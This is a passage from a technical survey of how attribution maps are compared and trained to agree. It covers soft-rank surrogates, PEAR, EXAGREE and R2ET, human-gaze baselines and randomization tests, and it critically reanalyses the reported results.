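| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 6.00 | -0.05 | 0.37 |
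| 0.01 | 5.68 | -24 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 4.72 | -7.7 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 3.72 | -1.2 | 0.75 |

At T = 0.001 the ranks are accurate, but the slope is too small to be of much use because the nearest other score is 0.01 away, which is ten times T. At T = 0.1 the slope is large enough to be useful, but the rank is off by more than 1. For a single pair of features, the slope is steepest when T is about 0.65 times the difference between their scores.

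The soft Spearman of 0.83 at T = 0.1 is higher than both the exact rho and the Pearson correlation of 0.75. At this temperature all four tail features have soft ranks between 3.9 and 4.7, so B's reversal of their order barely lowers the soft Spearman. As T grows further, the sigmoid becomes nearly linear over the range of the scores, so each soft rank becomes nearly a linear function of its score and soft Spearman approaches Pearson correlation. A high soft Spearman during training therefore does not guarantee a high Spearman's rho, and papers should report the exact value.

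Unlike exact ranks, soft ranks also depend on the scale of the map. Dividing all the scores by 100 has the same effect as multiplying T by 100. Gradient maps can differ a lot in scale between inputs, so it makes sense to normalize them before applying a fixed T.

Normalization doesn't help when the gaps within one map differ greatly. B's two highest scores, 0.50 and 0.30, are 0.20 apart, while the closest pair in the tail is 0.01 apart. At T = 0.01, the slope for either of the top two is less than a millionth. Gradient descent would rearrange the tail and leave the top two in the wrong order. Since attribution maps often have a few large scores and a long tail, a small T can make training focus on the features that matter least.

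### Soft ranks by projection

The pairwise method compares every feature with every other. For a 224 by 224 image, that is about 2.5 billion comparisons per map, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Blondel and colleagues showed how to compute soft ranks in time on the order of $n \log n$, about the same as sorting.

Their method treats a list of ranks as a point in space. The six possible rankings of three features, such as (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), are the corners of a hexagon. For $n$ features, the shape is called the permutahedron. To get the soft ranks, the method divides the scores by $-\varepsilon$, so that the highest score becomes the lowest number, and finds the point of the permutahedron nearest to the result. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the scaled scores lie far outside the shape and the nearest point is usually a corner, which is an exact ranking. If $\varepsilon$ is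 very large, the nearest point is close to the centre, where all features have the same rank.

One can find the nearest point without any geometry:

1. Sort the features by score and put each in its own group.
2. Merge two neighbouring groups if the difference between their average scores is less than $\varepsilon$ times the difference between their average ranks. Repeat until no more groups merge.
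3. In a group with average rank $\bar R$ and average score $\bar b$, give feature $i$ the soft rank $\bar R + (\bar b - b_i)/\varepsilon$.

For B with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, features 3, 4 and 5 merge. Their average rank is 5 and their average score is 0.033, so feature 3 gets 5 + (0.033 - 0.02)/0.02 = 5.67. The other three features are each alone in their group, so they keep their exact ranks.

| $\varepsilon$ | Soft ranks of B | Slope for feature 3 | Soft Spearman of A and B |
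| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 2, 1, 5.67, 5.17, 4.17, 3 | -33 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 2, 1, 5.10, 4.90, 4.50, 3.50 | -15 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 3.37, 3.17, 3.65, 3.64, 3.62, 3.57 | -0.8 | 0.75 |

A feature alone in its group has a slope of zero, so the order of B's top two features gets no gradient in the first three rows. For A and B, all six features merge into one group once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.13. The soft ranks are then a linear function of the scores, and soft Spearman equals the Pearson correlation. Training on "soft Spearman" with a large $\varepsilon$ may therefore be the same as training on Pearson correlation.

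The soft ranks never reverse the order of two features, though they can have kinks where groups merge. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) describes a library of such operators that includes a version without kinks, but that version can't use the same fast merging algorithm.

The projection method's advantage appears only with many features. In a test on batches of 128 random vectors, the pairwise method ran out of memory at 3,000 scores, or at 2,500 with backpropagation, while the projection method did not. But when Blondel and colleagues trained a classifier with 100 classes, the pairwise method took 16 hours and the projection method took 21, because the pairwise comparisons ran on a GPU and the merging did not. For a table with seven columns, the simple formula is good enough.

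Blondel and colleagues also used soft ranks to train linear models that predict rankings. The loss was the squared difference between the predicted soft ranks and the true ranks. Adding soft ranks to the models improved Spearman's rho on 15 of 21 datasets, made little difference on 4 and worsened it on 2. The models ranked labels rather than attribution scores, so the experiment shows that soft ranks can work as a training signal but not that they work for attribution maps.

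The same projection gives a differentiable top-k operator if we replace the ranks with a list of k ones and $n-k$ zeros and project the scores divided by $+\varepsilon$. For B with k = 3 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the soft mask is (1, 1, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.50), while the exact mask is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the soft masks of A and B feature by feature, summing the products and dividing by k gives a soft overlap of 0.73, compared with an exact overlap of 0.67. Raising B's third score slightly raises the soft overlap, which therefore provides a nonzero gradient for training. But A's soft overlap with itself is only 0.78, so the score needs rescaling before it can be read as an overlap.

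### PEAR: training two attribution methods to agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues used soft ranks to train networks on which different attribution methods agree. Their method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularizer), computes two maps for each training example and adds their similarity to the objective. Write $p$ for the Pearson correlation between the maps and $s$ for the soft Spearman correlation of their magnitudes. The loss in the paper is

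$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda\big(\mu s + (1-\mu)p\big),$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss, $\lambda$ is the weight on agreement and $\mu$ is Spearman's share of it. Training minimizes the loss, so this formula would reward disagreement. To reward agreement, one has to subtract the correlations:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big(\mu s + (1-\mu)p\big).$$

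Agreement rose in the experiments, so the code presumably has the right sign.

Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted one loss that would improve all six of the agreement measures from Krishna and colleagues. The loss has two terms because each correlation can miss a difference that the other detects. The earlier pair of maps with identical magnitudes had a Spearman correlation of 1 but r = -0.83, and another pair had r = 1 but different rankings. With their usual $\mu$ of 0.75, the pair with identical magnitudes gets 0.54.

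The soft ranks come from a software package that implements the projection method. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't list the value of $\varepsilon$ among their settings, so it is hard to know how close their second term is to Spearman's rho. With a large $\varepsilon$, it would be a Pearson correlation of the absolute scores, which would differ from $p$ mainly in ignoring signs.

They trained on the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Both are differentiable, and they can be expected to agree on a simple model. The plain gradient is the slope at the input, and Integrated Gradients uses the average slope along a path to the input. If the slope is the same everywhere, as in a linear model, the two are equal.

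This argument holds only if Integrated Gradients leaves out the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline, as PEAR's version seems to do. The two methods agreed on 87% of feature pairs before any special training, whereas Krishna and colleagues found poor agreement.

The experiments used three tables of data with six or seven features each: Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units. On California Housing, training with $\lambda = 0.5$ had this effect on pairwise rank agreement:

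| Pair of methods | Ordinary training | PEAR | Kendall's tau implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient and Integrated Gradients | 87% | 96% | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad and LIME | 56% | 79% | 0.12 to 0.58 |

The second row is more impressive because neither SmoothGrad nor LIME was used in training, and their agreement started only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. All values come from test data.

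Agreement has a cost in accuracy, which varies by dataset:

| Model | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 74.4% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Ordinary network | 79.1% | 84.9% | 81.3% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$, both terms | 79.0% | 83.2% | 80.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$, Pearson only | 79.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$, Spearman only | 79.2% | 83.7% | 79.6% |
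| $\lambda = 0.75$, both terms | 77.9% | 82.5% | 79.0% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network beats a linear model, since otherwise one could just use the linear model. Networks trained with both terms always beat it. On California Housing with $\lambda = 0.5$, the network trained with both terms lost about half of its advantage over the linear model, and the network trained with Pearson correlation alone was less accurate than the linear model.

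They also plotted agreement against accuracy for several values of $\mu$. In the case they highlight, $\mu = 0.75$ gave a better trade-off than either correlation alone, but the best value changed with the dataset and the agreement measure.

#### Are the explanations still useful?

Two methods could also agree because both have become uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones, which can't help the prediction. They counted how often an explanation put at least one random feature in its top five. With random rankings, this would happen more than 98% of the time.

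| Dataset and method | Ordinary training | PEAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity, LIME | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Electricity, SHAP | 16.0% | 9.5% |
| Bank Marketing, SmoothGrad | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| California Housing, LIME | 22.6% | 21.2% |
| California Housing, SHAP | 8.7% | 20.4% |

On Electricity, the rate fell for all six attribution methods. On Bank Marketing, it fell for five and stayed at zero for the other. But on California Housing it rose for five of the six, and more than doubled for SHAP. The researchers conclude that training doesn't corrupt the explanations, because they see no systematic increase. I think that is fair for Electricity and Bank Marketing but too generous for California Housing.

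The test is also easy to pass, because an explanation can keep random features out of its top five and still put the real features in the wrong order. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that no one tested whether people make better decisions with these explanations.

#### Does the network become linear?

Since the two trained maps match on a linear model, PEAR may work by making the network more linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues fitted a linear model to the network's output on random planes through the input space, each passing through three test examples. The average error of this fit fell as $\lambda$ increased, so the networks seemed to become more linear.

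They then made networks more linear in another way, with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The fitting error fell by a similar amount, but agreement between the attribution methods hardly improved. They conclude that linearity alone is not enough to make the methods agree.

This comparison may be misleading because the error was absolute. Halving all of a network's outputs would halve the error without making the network any more linear, and weight decay tends to shrink outputs. Dividing the error by the spread of the outputs on each plane would show whether the two kinds of network were equally linear.

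### EXAGREE: choosing among equally accurate models

A Rashomon set is a collection of models that are about equally accurate on a dataset but may rely on different features. *EXAGREE* (Li, Deng and Barnard, 2024) searches this set for a model whose feature ranking matches the one a user asks for. For example, if a doctor expects blood pressure to matter more than age, the method looks for an accurate model that ranks them that way.

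It works as follows:

1. Start with a trained model and attach an extra layer, called a mask, that alters its behaviour. Sample many masks and keep those that leave the loss within a set limit.
2. For each mask, measure how much the loss rises when random values replace a feature. This gives one importance score per feature for the whole dataset, where an ordinary attribution map is for a single input.
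3. Train a small network to predict these importance scores from the mask. Unlike the measurement in step 2, this network is easy to differentiate.
4. Convert the predicted scores to soft ranks, and use gradient descent to find masks whose ranks have a high Spearman correlation with the requested ranking.

The soft ranks come from a differentiable sorting network. An ordinary sorting network compares pairs of numbers in a fixed sequence and swaps those in the wrong order. The differentiable version makes partial swaps, so a small change in a score has a small effect on the result. The search produces several candidate models because different rankings can have the same Spearman correlation with the target. The final evaluation uses the real importance scores, not the predicted ones.

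Li and colleagues used the coefficients of a logistic regression as the requested ranking on all six datasets, instead of asking actual users. This table compares the importance scores of the model they started from with those of the model they selected. Rank agreement here covers the top quarter of features.

| Dataset and starting model | Spearman's rho | Rank agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income, logistic regression | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0 to 0.25 |
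| Adult Income, neural network | 0.85 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Synthetic data, logistic regression | 0.97 to 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Synthetic data, neural network | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.20 to 0.20 |

These gains are mostly small, and the selected model didn't always beat other attribution methods. LIME did better on one credit dataset, and the plain gradient of a logistic regression matches its coefficients perfectly by definition. On three datasets that record gender, the selected models narrowed the gap between men and women in how well the explanations matched the target.

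The paper describes a closer match as greater faithfulness, but that is the wrong word for a neural network, because the target ranking describes a different model, the logistic regression. Users may find a neural network easier to accept if its importance scores resemble the regression's coefficients, but the resemblance isn't evidence that the scores describe the network correctly.

A revised version by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) separates agreement with the user's ranking, which it calls plausibility, from agreement with the model's true ranking, which it calls faithfulness. It lists faithfulness as unavailable for neural networks. The largest gains it reports across six datasets are 0.43 in faithfulness and 0.51 in plausibility, both measured by Spearman correlation, with no loss of accuracy.

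Some requests can't be met. If age is more important than blood pressure in every accurate model, no search will find an accurate model that reverses them. That could be useful to know, since it suggests that the data determine the order, rather than an arbitrary choice of model. But the method samples only part of the Rashomon set, so a failed search doesn't prove that no such model exists.

### R2ET: widening the gap below the top k

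*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents R2ET, a method for keeping the top k features the same when someone alters the input slightly. R2ET needs no ranks, because a feature can't drop out of the top k unless its score falls below that of a feature outside it, which is harder when the gap between the two scores is wide and changes slowly.

Write $I_i(x)$ for the score of feature $i$, and $h_{ij}(x) = I_i(x) - I_j(x)$ for the gap between a top-k feature $i$ and another feature $j$. The thickness of the pair is the average gap on the way from the input $x$ to an altered input $x'$, averaged again over many altered inputs:

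$$\Theta_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h_{ij}\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,dt\right].$$

The top-k thickness is the average of $\Theta_{ij}$ over all $k(n-k)$ such pairs.

Computing this directly would take two backward passes for every point on every path. R2ET instead uses a lower bound. Let $H_i$ be the gradient of feature $i$'s score with respect to the input, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest allowed change to the input. Then

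$$\Theta_{ij} \;\ge\; h_{ij}(x) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\|.$$

To see why, suppose the input moves a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that closes the gap fastest. The gap shrinks by $\epsilon\|H_i - H_j\|$ by the end of the path, and by half of that on average. This assumes the gap changes at a constant rate, so the bound is only approximate. It can fail badly if ReLU units switch on or off along the path.

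A positive thickness doesn't guarantee that the order survives. In map A, features 3 and 4 score 0.10 and 0.05, a gap of 0.05. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\|H_3 - H_4\|$ is 0.6, the thickness is at least 0.05 - 0.03 = 0.02. But at the end of the path the gap is 0.05 - 0.06 = -0.01, so the features have changed places. The paper has a stricter result for this purpose. The order of a pair can't change as long as the input moves less than $h_{ij}$ divided by the largest value of $\|H_i - H_j\|$ nearby, which here is about 0.083. Training on that ratio directly was less stable, so R2ET uses separate terms:

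$$\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\,\sum_{j > k} h_{ij}(x) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\|.$$

The features are numbered from the highest score to the lowest, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The $\lambda_1$ term widens the gaps between scores, and the $\lambda_2$ term limits the curvature. The sum of the gaps is a weighted sum of scores, and one can estimate the curvature by comparing gradients at two nearby points. The two terms together add two backward passes per training step, whereas adversarial training can take 40 iterations per step to search for a harmful input.

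R2ET keeps the feature ranking the network had at the previous training step. It has no labels for which features should be in the top k, so it may also stabilize a poor ranking.

#### What the gap term measures

If the scores are non-negative and add up to 1, the sum of the gaps equals $nS - k$, where $S$ is the total importance of the top k features. Apart from the constants $n$ and $k$, this is the same quantity that Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack is designed to reduce. It has the same weakness, since it can rise even as a feature drops out of the top k if large gaps elsewhere offset the one that has closed.

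A variant called R2ET-mm counters this by using only k pairs with small gaps, near the boundary of the top k. Chen, Guo and colleagues also considered replacing each gap with a sigmoid, as in the pairwise soft rank, but rejected it because its gradient can vanish. A vanishing gradient is a drawback when a pair is badly out of order, but it helps when a pair is already far apart in the right order, because training can then concentrate on pairs whose order is at risk.

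They also rejected top-k losses from image classification, which assume that no two scores differ by more than 1. Gradients can differ by more, though normalizing each map would remove that particular obstacle.

#### Results

The researchers tested R2ET on eight datasets against an attack that tries to close the gaps without changing the prediction. They measured P@k, the top-k overlap between the rankings before and after the attack, with k = 8 for the three tabular datasets and k = 50 for the rest. The table leaves out the eighth dataset because they ranked neurons there instead of input features. ADHD and BP are datasets of brain networks. The last three columns show the two terms of the loss separately and together.

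| Dataset | Ordinary | Softplus in place of ReLU | Curvature term only | Gap term only | Both (R2ET) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 87.6% | 97.4% | 87.1% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Bank | 83.0% | 95.4% | 78.4% | 100.0% | 80.4% |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 99.5% | 82.6% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| MNIST | 59.0% | 62.9% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 67.2% | 77.1% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 42.5% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 71.6% |
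| BP | 69.4% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |

R2ET improved on ordinary training on every dataset except Bank, but combining its two terms clearly beat using either one alone only on ADHD. On Bank, the gap term alone kept the top eight features perfectly stable, and adding the curvature term lowered the overlap to 80.4%, below ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the curvature term alone did better than the combination. The R2ET-mm variant reached 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on BP. The curvature-only network reached 75.0% on BP, but its predictions were noticeably worse than those of the other networks, so the comparison isn't fair.

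Chen, Guo and colleagues recommend the gap term alone for data with few features and the full loss for data with many. This rule fits most of their results, but they arrived at it after seeing those results. They also tested four variants of their own method, which gave the best of the four an advantage over each single competitor.

On COMPAS, where k is half of the 16 features, correcting for chance lowers the overlap from 0.84 to 0.68 for ordinary training and from 0.92 to 0.84 for R2ET.

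Attacking the distance between maps was usually much less effective than attacking the gaps. On ADHD, the ordinary network kept 81.1% of its top features under the distance attack but only 45.5% under the gap attack. This is further evidence that the distance between two maps is a poor measure of how well their top k features match.

The stability didn't always extend to other attribution methods. Training used plain gradients. The overlap of the networks' Integrated Gradients maps rose from 82.8% to 90.4% on MNIST but fell from 71.8% to 54.0% on Adult, where every other variant of R2ET also did worse than ordinary training. The paper's statement that R2ET and its variants have the highest overlap whatever the attribution method is therefore wrong for Integrated Gradients on Adult.

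Faithfulness tests also gave mixed results. One test removes the highest-ranked features until the prediction changes, so removing a smaller share of features is better. R2ET reduced this share from 37% to 18% on MNIST but raised it from 24% to 32% on Adult.

#### Does thickness explain the results?

For R2ET on COMPAS, thickness had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps an attack needed to swap a first pair of features, compared with 0.06 for curvature. But this thickness was calculated from inputs that an attack had altered, so it partly measured the outcome it was supposed to predict. With random noise in place of the attack, the correlation fell to 0.31.

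The reported thickness may not be the average gap either. On COMPAS it is 0.95 for the ordinary network, whose largest gradients average only about 0.3, too small for a gap that wide. The values would make more sense as the share of comparisons that keep their order, a version of thickness that the paper defines but doesn't train on. If so, the correlation shows that networks with a stable order are hard to attack, but it is weaker evidence on whether widening the average gap is the best way to stabilize the order.

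The researchers say that R2ET doesn't always perform best because it optimizes a substitute for thickness. They also note that their theory covers only gradient-based attribution methods and that they haven't yet studied very noisy data.

### What each surrogate preserves

Small changes to map A show the differences between these surrogates most clearly. The soft Spearman column uses pairwise soft ranks with T = 0.01. The average gap is between A's original top two features and the other four, and it is 0.35 for the unchanged map.

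| Change to A | Pearson correlation | Soft Spearman | Average gap, k = 2 | Top-2 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse the four tail features | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Swap features 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Swap features 2 and 3 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Flatten to (0.20, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16, 0.15, 0.14) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1 |

Training on soft Spearman helps preserve the order of all features, including the low-scoring ones. It is the right choice if every position matters, as it might with seven columns of loan data, but a poor one for an image with thousands of faint pixels. Pearson correlation depends mostly on the large scores, so training on it helps preserve those and has little effect on the small ones.

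Neither can distinguish the two swaps in the middle rows, although only one of them changes which features are in the top two. The average gap can, because it depends on which features are in the top k and not on their order within it. The gap also falls sharply in the last row, even though every feature keeps its place there. This drop is a useful warning if someone might alter the input further, since a map this flat is easy to reorder, but it would be a misleading measure of how similar the two maps are now.

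The experiments don't show which surrogate works best because they measure different kinds of agreement. PEAR compares two attribution methods on the same input, EXAGREE compares a model with a requested ranking, and R2ET compares one method's maps before and after an attack. Chen, Guo and colleagues compared R2ET with adversarial training, but they used a fast version chosen to match R2ET's training time, and they didn't test FAR or IGR. It is still unknown whether a gap term keeps the top k more stable than the correlation losses in FAR and IGR under the same attack and on the same network.

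## Whether a high score means that two maps highlight the same features

Two maps can have a high similarity score without highlighting the same features if both follow the outline of the same object or both favour the centre of the picture. Even when they do highlight the same features, the models behind them may use those features differently.

People use similarity scores to support three different claims, which need different evidence:

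| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| The maps give similar values | Pearson correlation, or a plain distance if the scale matters |
| The maps select the same features | Top-k overlap corrected for chance, with some location tolerance on images |
| The maps reflect the same reasons in the model | Experiments that change the input or the model |

Rank correlation tests whether the maps put all the features in the same order. This is stricter than testing whether they select the same features, and the order of the low-ranked features can determine the result. A high Pearson correlation supports only the claim about the maps' values. For example, maps A and B from the first section have r = 0.75 but different top features.

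Comparing two maps cannot establish that they reflect the same reasons. For example, the models $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ both have the gradient map (2, 1) at the input (1, 2), so every similarity measure gives a perfect score. Setting either feature to zero also lowers the output by 2 in both models. But the first model adds the features' contributions, while the second needs both features to produce any output. Detecting this difference requires setting both features to zero together, which lowers the output by 4 in the first model and by only 2 in the second.

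### How people judge similarity

Most evidence about which scores match human judgement comes from eye-fixation maps, which predict where people will look in a picture. The 2023 paper *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* applies the same measures to attribution maps.

*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, by Bylinskii and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people saw pairs of predicted maps and chose the one closer to the true fixation map. The experimenters then checked which of nine measures ranked the prediction models as people did. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) trains a measure on such choices, and this measure agreed with people more consistently than existing ones did.

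Human judgement is a biased standard, though. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that the brightest places dominate a visual comparison and that people hardly notice small values. When two maps differ only in the tail, as in the dispute that Jukić and colleagues started, we should expect viewers to agree with Pearson correlation or top-k overlap rather than with rank correlation. These measures are therefore better guides to what a viewer notices, but a faint region can still matter to the model.

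Pearson correlation doesn't distinguish a miss from a false alarm. Suppose a reference map marks 20 of 100 pixels, all equally.

| Map to compare | Pearson correlation | Histogram intersection | Share of the reference covered | Share of the map inside the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks 10 of the 20 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Marks all 20 and 16 others | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |

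Histogram intersection scales each map to sum to 1 and adds the smaller of the two values at every pixel. Bylinskii and colleagues find that it penalizes misses more than false alarms, whereas r treats them symmetrically. The last two columns are more useful than either score if, say, a doctor wants to know whether a map leaves out part of a tumour.

The form of a map also affects its score. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) found that seven measures ranked the same fixation models very inconsistently. It then converted each model's predictions into a probability distribution and derived a map suited to each measure. Maps from different models for the same measure looked more alike than maps from one model for different measures. The rankings became much more consistent when the models used the same type of map, but some disagreement remained.

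Direct evidence is weaker for attribution maps. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that displacement of the centre of mass matched visible change best, but they did not base this on a survey. Kamath and colleagues did run a survey, but it mixed similarity with whether a map seemed reasonable.

Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, tested how well people could identify objects using different attribution maps. Participants saw an almost black image and had a minute to name the object in it. Every four seconds the website uncovered more pixels, starting with those that a map ranked highest. The study used 102 images, and 76 registered participants completed 3,836 rounds.

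People made one set of maps by marking the informative parts of each image in an online game. The others came from three methods. Occlusion covers patches of the image and records how much the model's confidence falls. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. ProtoPNet is a network that compares parts of an image with learned examples.

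| Source of the map | Images recognized | Average pixels shown | Spearman correlation with the human maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 81% | 3,007 | |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 | Mostly weak and positive |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | Often zero or slightly negative |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 | Often zero or slightly negative |

Very different maps therefore helped people about equally well, although ProtoPNet's higher rate may be partly due to the larger area it uncovered. The tail of the ranking probably isn't the only reason the correlations are low. If two maps each mark a different tenth of an image and leave the rest at zero, their Spearman correlation is about -0.11, almost the lowest such maps can have. So a slightly negative value can mean that the marked regions don't overlap at all. People can recognize a plane from its wing or its tail, so a map can be useful without resembling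 the human one.

### Model heatmaps and human gaze

Recent studies report correlations between 0.4 and 0.7 for many comparisons of model heatmaps with human attention, but most omit the baselines needed to judge these values.

| Study and maps | Images | Pearson correlation | Baseline for the gaze comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stefani and colleagues, Grad-CAM | Birds | 0.74 | None |
| The same | Faces | 0.68 | None |
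| The same | Chest X-rays | 0.15 | None |
| Ayyar and colleagues, seven methods | Buildings | 0.39 to 0.49 | None |
| The same | Everyday scenes | 0.55 to 0.68 | None |
| Wang and Vallejo, four AI models | Scenes with possible hazards | 0.43 to 0.57 | Chance level for one other measure |

Bylinskii and colleagues measured such baselines on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people. NSS, in the third column, is the average score at the places where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean. AUC is the probability that such a place scores higher than another pixel.

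| Prediction | Pearson correlation | NSS | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One viewer's gaze | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 |
| A blob in the centre | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| The gaze map of another photograph | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Random values | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A centre blob that doesn't depend on the picture reaches r = 0.38, because people tend to look at the centre and photographers tend to put the subject there. This value doesn't transfer directly to other images. A centre blob might score higher on bird portraits, where the bird usually fills the middle, and lower on X-rays.

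The face results of Stefani and colleagues show that r can be high even when two maps emphasize different features. Viewers looked mainly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while the convolutional network's maps emphasized the mouth and cheeks, which presumably help it classify expressions. Yet r was 0.68, and 0.71 with a related method called Score-CAM. Both maps are high on the face and low around it, which raises r a lot.

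The reference maps also differ. The bird maps come from 25 people who had first compared two species and so were looking for distinguishing details. The face maps come from 20 people who viewed the faces freely, and the X-ray maps come from a single radiologist. One person's gaze is a noisy reference, which limits how high r can go for any model.

Stefani and colleagues also conclude that freezing most of a vision transformer's weights during fine-tuning brought its X-ray maps closer to the radiologist's gaze. Jensen-Shannon similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but alignment got worse by Pearson correlation, which fell from 0.16 to -0.04. Accuracy also fell, from 81% to 74%.

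Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) tested seven methods for vision transformers, including two of their own, in *There is More to Attention*. For 1,000 everyday scenes, they compared the methods' maps with human maps, which came from people moving a mouse over the image as a substitute for eye tracking. The measures gave conflicting results on these scenes. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, had r = 0.67, but its AUC of 0.49 and NSS of -0.05 were both at chance level.

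They suggest that AUC and NSS are low because these scenes contain several objects. I doubt that this fully explains the low scores. A human map is normally a blurred version of the recorded points, and the sum of products of two maps is the same whichever one is blurred. So r = 0.67 implies that a blurred copy of the AttnLRP map is well above average at the recorded points, while the NSS implies that the unblurred map is only average there. Both could be true if people consistently pointed just beside the peaks. It seems more likely that the points and the human maps didn't line up, for example because someone resized only one of them.

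*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, by Wang and Vallejo, reports correlations between human gaze and model heatmaps of r = 0.57 for Gemini Pro, 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.51 for Gemini Flash and 0.43 for Claude. The researchers asked each model to predict where people would look during ten seconds of free viewing, and told it to prioritise faces, vehicles and hazards and to favour the centre slightly. The correlations therefore measure how well the models predict human gaze. The heatmaps aren't attribution maps, and they don't show which parts of the image a model relied on for any other answer.

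All four models beat the AUC chance level of 0.5, which is an easy standard. GPT-4o's 0.81 is only a little above the 0.78 that a centre blob reached on the photographs in the baseline table. Without a centre-blob control on the same 33 images, we can't tell how much the models' scores reflect information about the scenes beyond the instructions in the prompt.

### Agreement that comes from the input

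Maps of the same image can correlate because the image itself is part of both. For example, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the model has learned.

To see how large this effect can be, take a handwritten digit with 150 white pixels of value 1 and 634 black pixels of value 0. Multiply it by two sets of independent, normally distributed random numbers in place of gradients. The expected similarity of the two products is:

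| Comparison | Pearson correlation | Spearman's rho |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute maps, all pixels | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Signed maps, all pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute maps, white pixels only | 0 | 0 |

The "gradients" here are unrelated. In the absolute maps, all the similarity comes from the black pixels, which rank lowest in both. Signed maps avoid this because the random signs cancel. Restricting the comparison to the white pixels also works, with the advantage that it still compares magnitudes.

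Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they multiplied an actual input by random vectors. They concluded that the input's structure dominates the product, especially for sparse inputs such as digits.

Edges in an image can make two maps agree even when neither map is multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a very small network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. Each pixel away from the border affects nine filter outputs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights for the outputs that are on. In a uniform area, all nine outputs are the same, so they are all on or all off, and the gradient is either the sum of all nine weights or zero. Near an edge, some outputs are on and others are off, which usually gives a different value.

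An untrained filter can therefore outline the objects in a picture. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces images that closely resemble some attribution maps. An outline of the bird looks like a good explanation to a person who already expects the bird to matter.

### Randomization tests

For the random-weights test introduced in the first section, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, a standard image network, block by block from the output towards the input. They did this in 17 steps and compared each new map with the original. In a separate experiment, they randomized one layer at a time.

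The test used four measures of similarity: Spearman correlation of the absolute maps, Spearman correlation of the signed maps, SSIM (which compares local brightness, contrast and structure), and Pearson correlation of local edge directions. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed.

Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient failed when measured by absolute rank correlation but passed when measured by signed rank correlation, for the reason given in the first section. SSIM and the edge measure stayed high, like the absolute correlation. The digit calculation above gives the same pattern, so the two results don't really conflict. A user who looks only at which parts of the picture are highlighted would miss the change.

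In the second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training examples, though their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The Integrated Gradients map of a digit changed mainly in its signs. The digit remained clearly visible, so an analyst could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation from a working model.

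#### Criticism of the test

Low similarity between maps before and after randomizing a model's weights is weak evidence that an attribution method works. A method that produced random noise would also pass this test, because two independent noise maps have an expected correlation of zero. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* infers from low similarity that the regions its model highlights are "indeed what the model sees", but the test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

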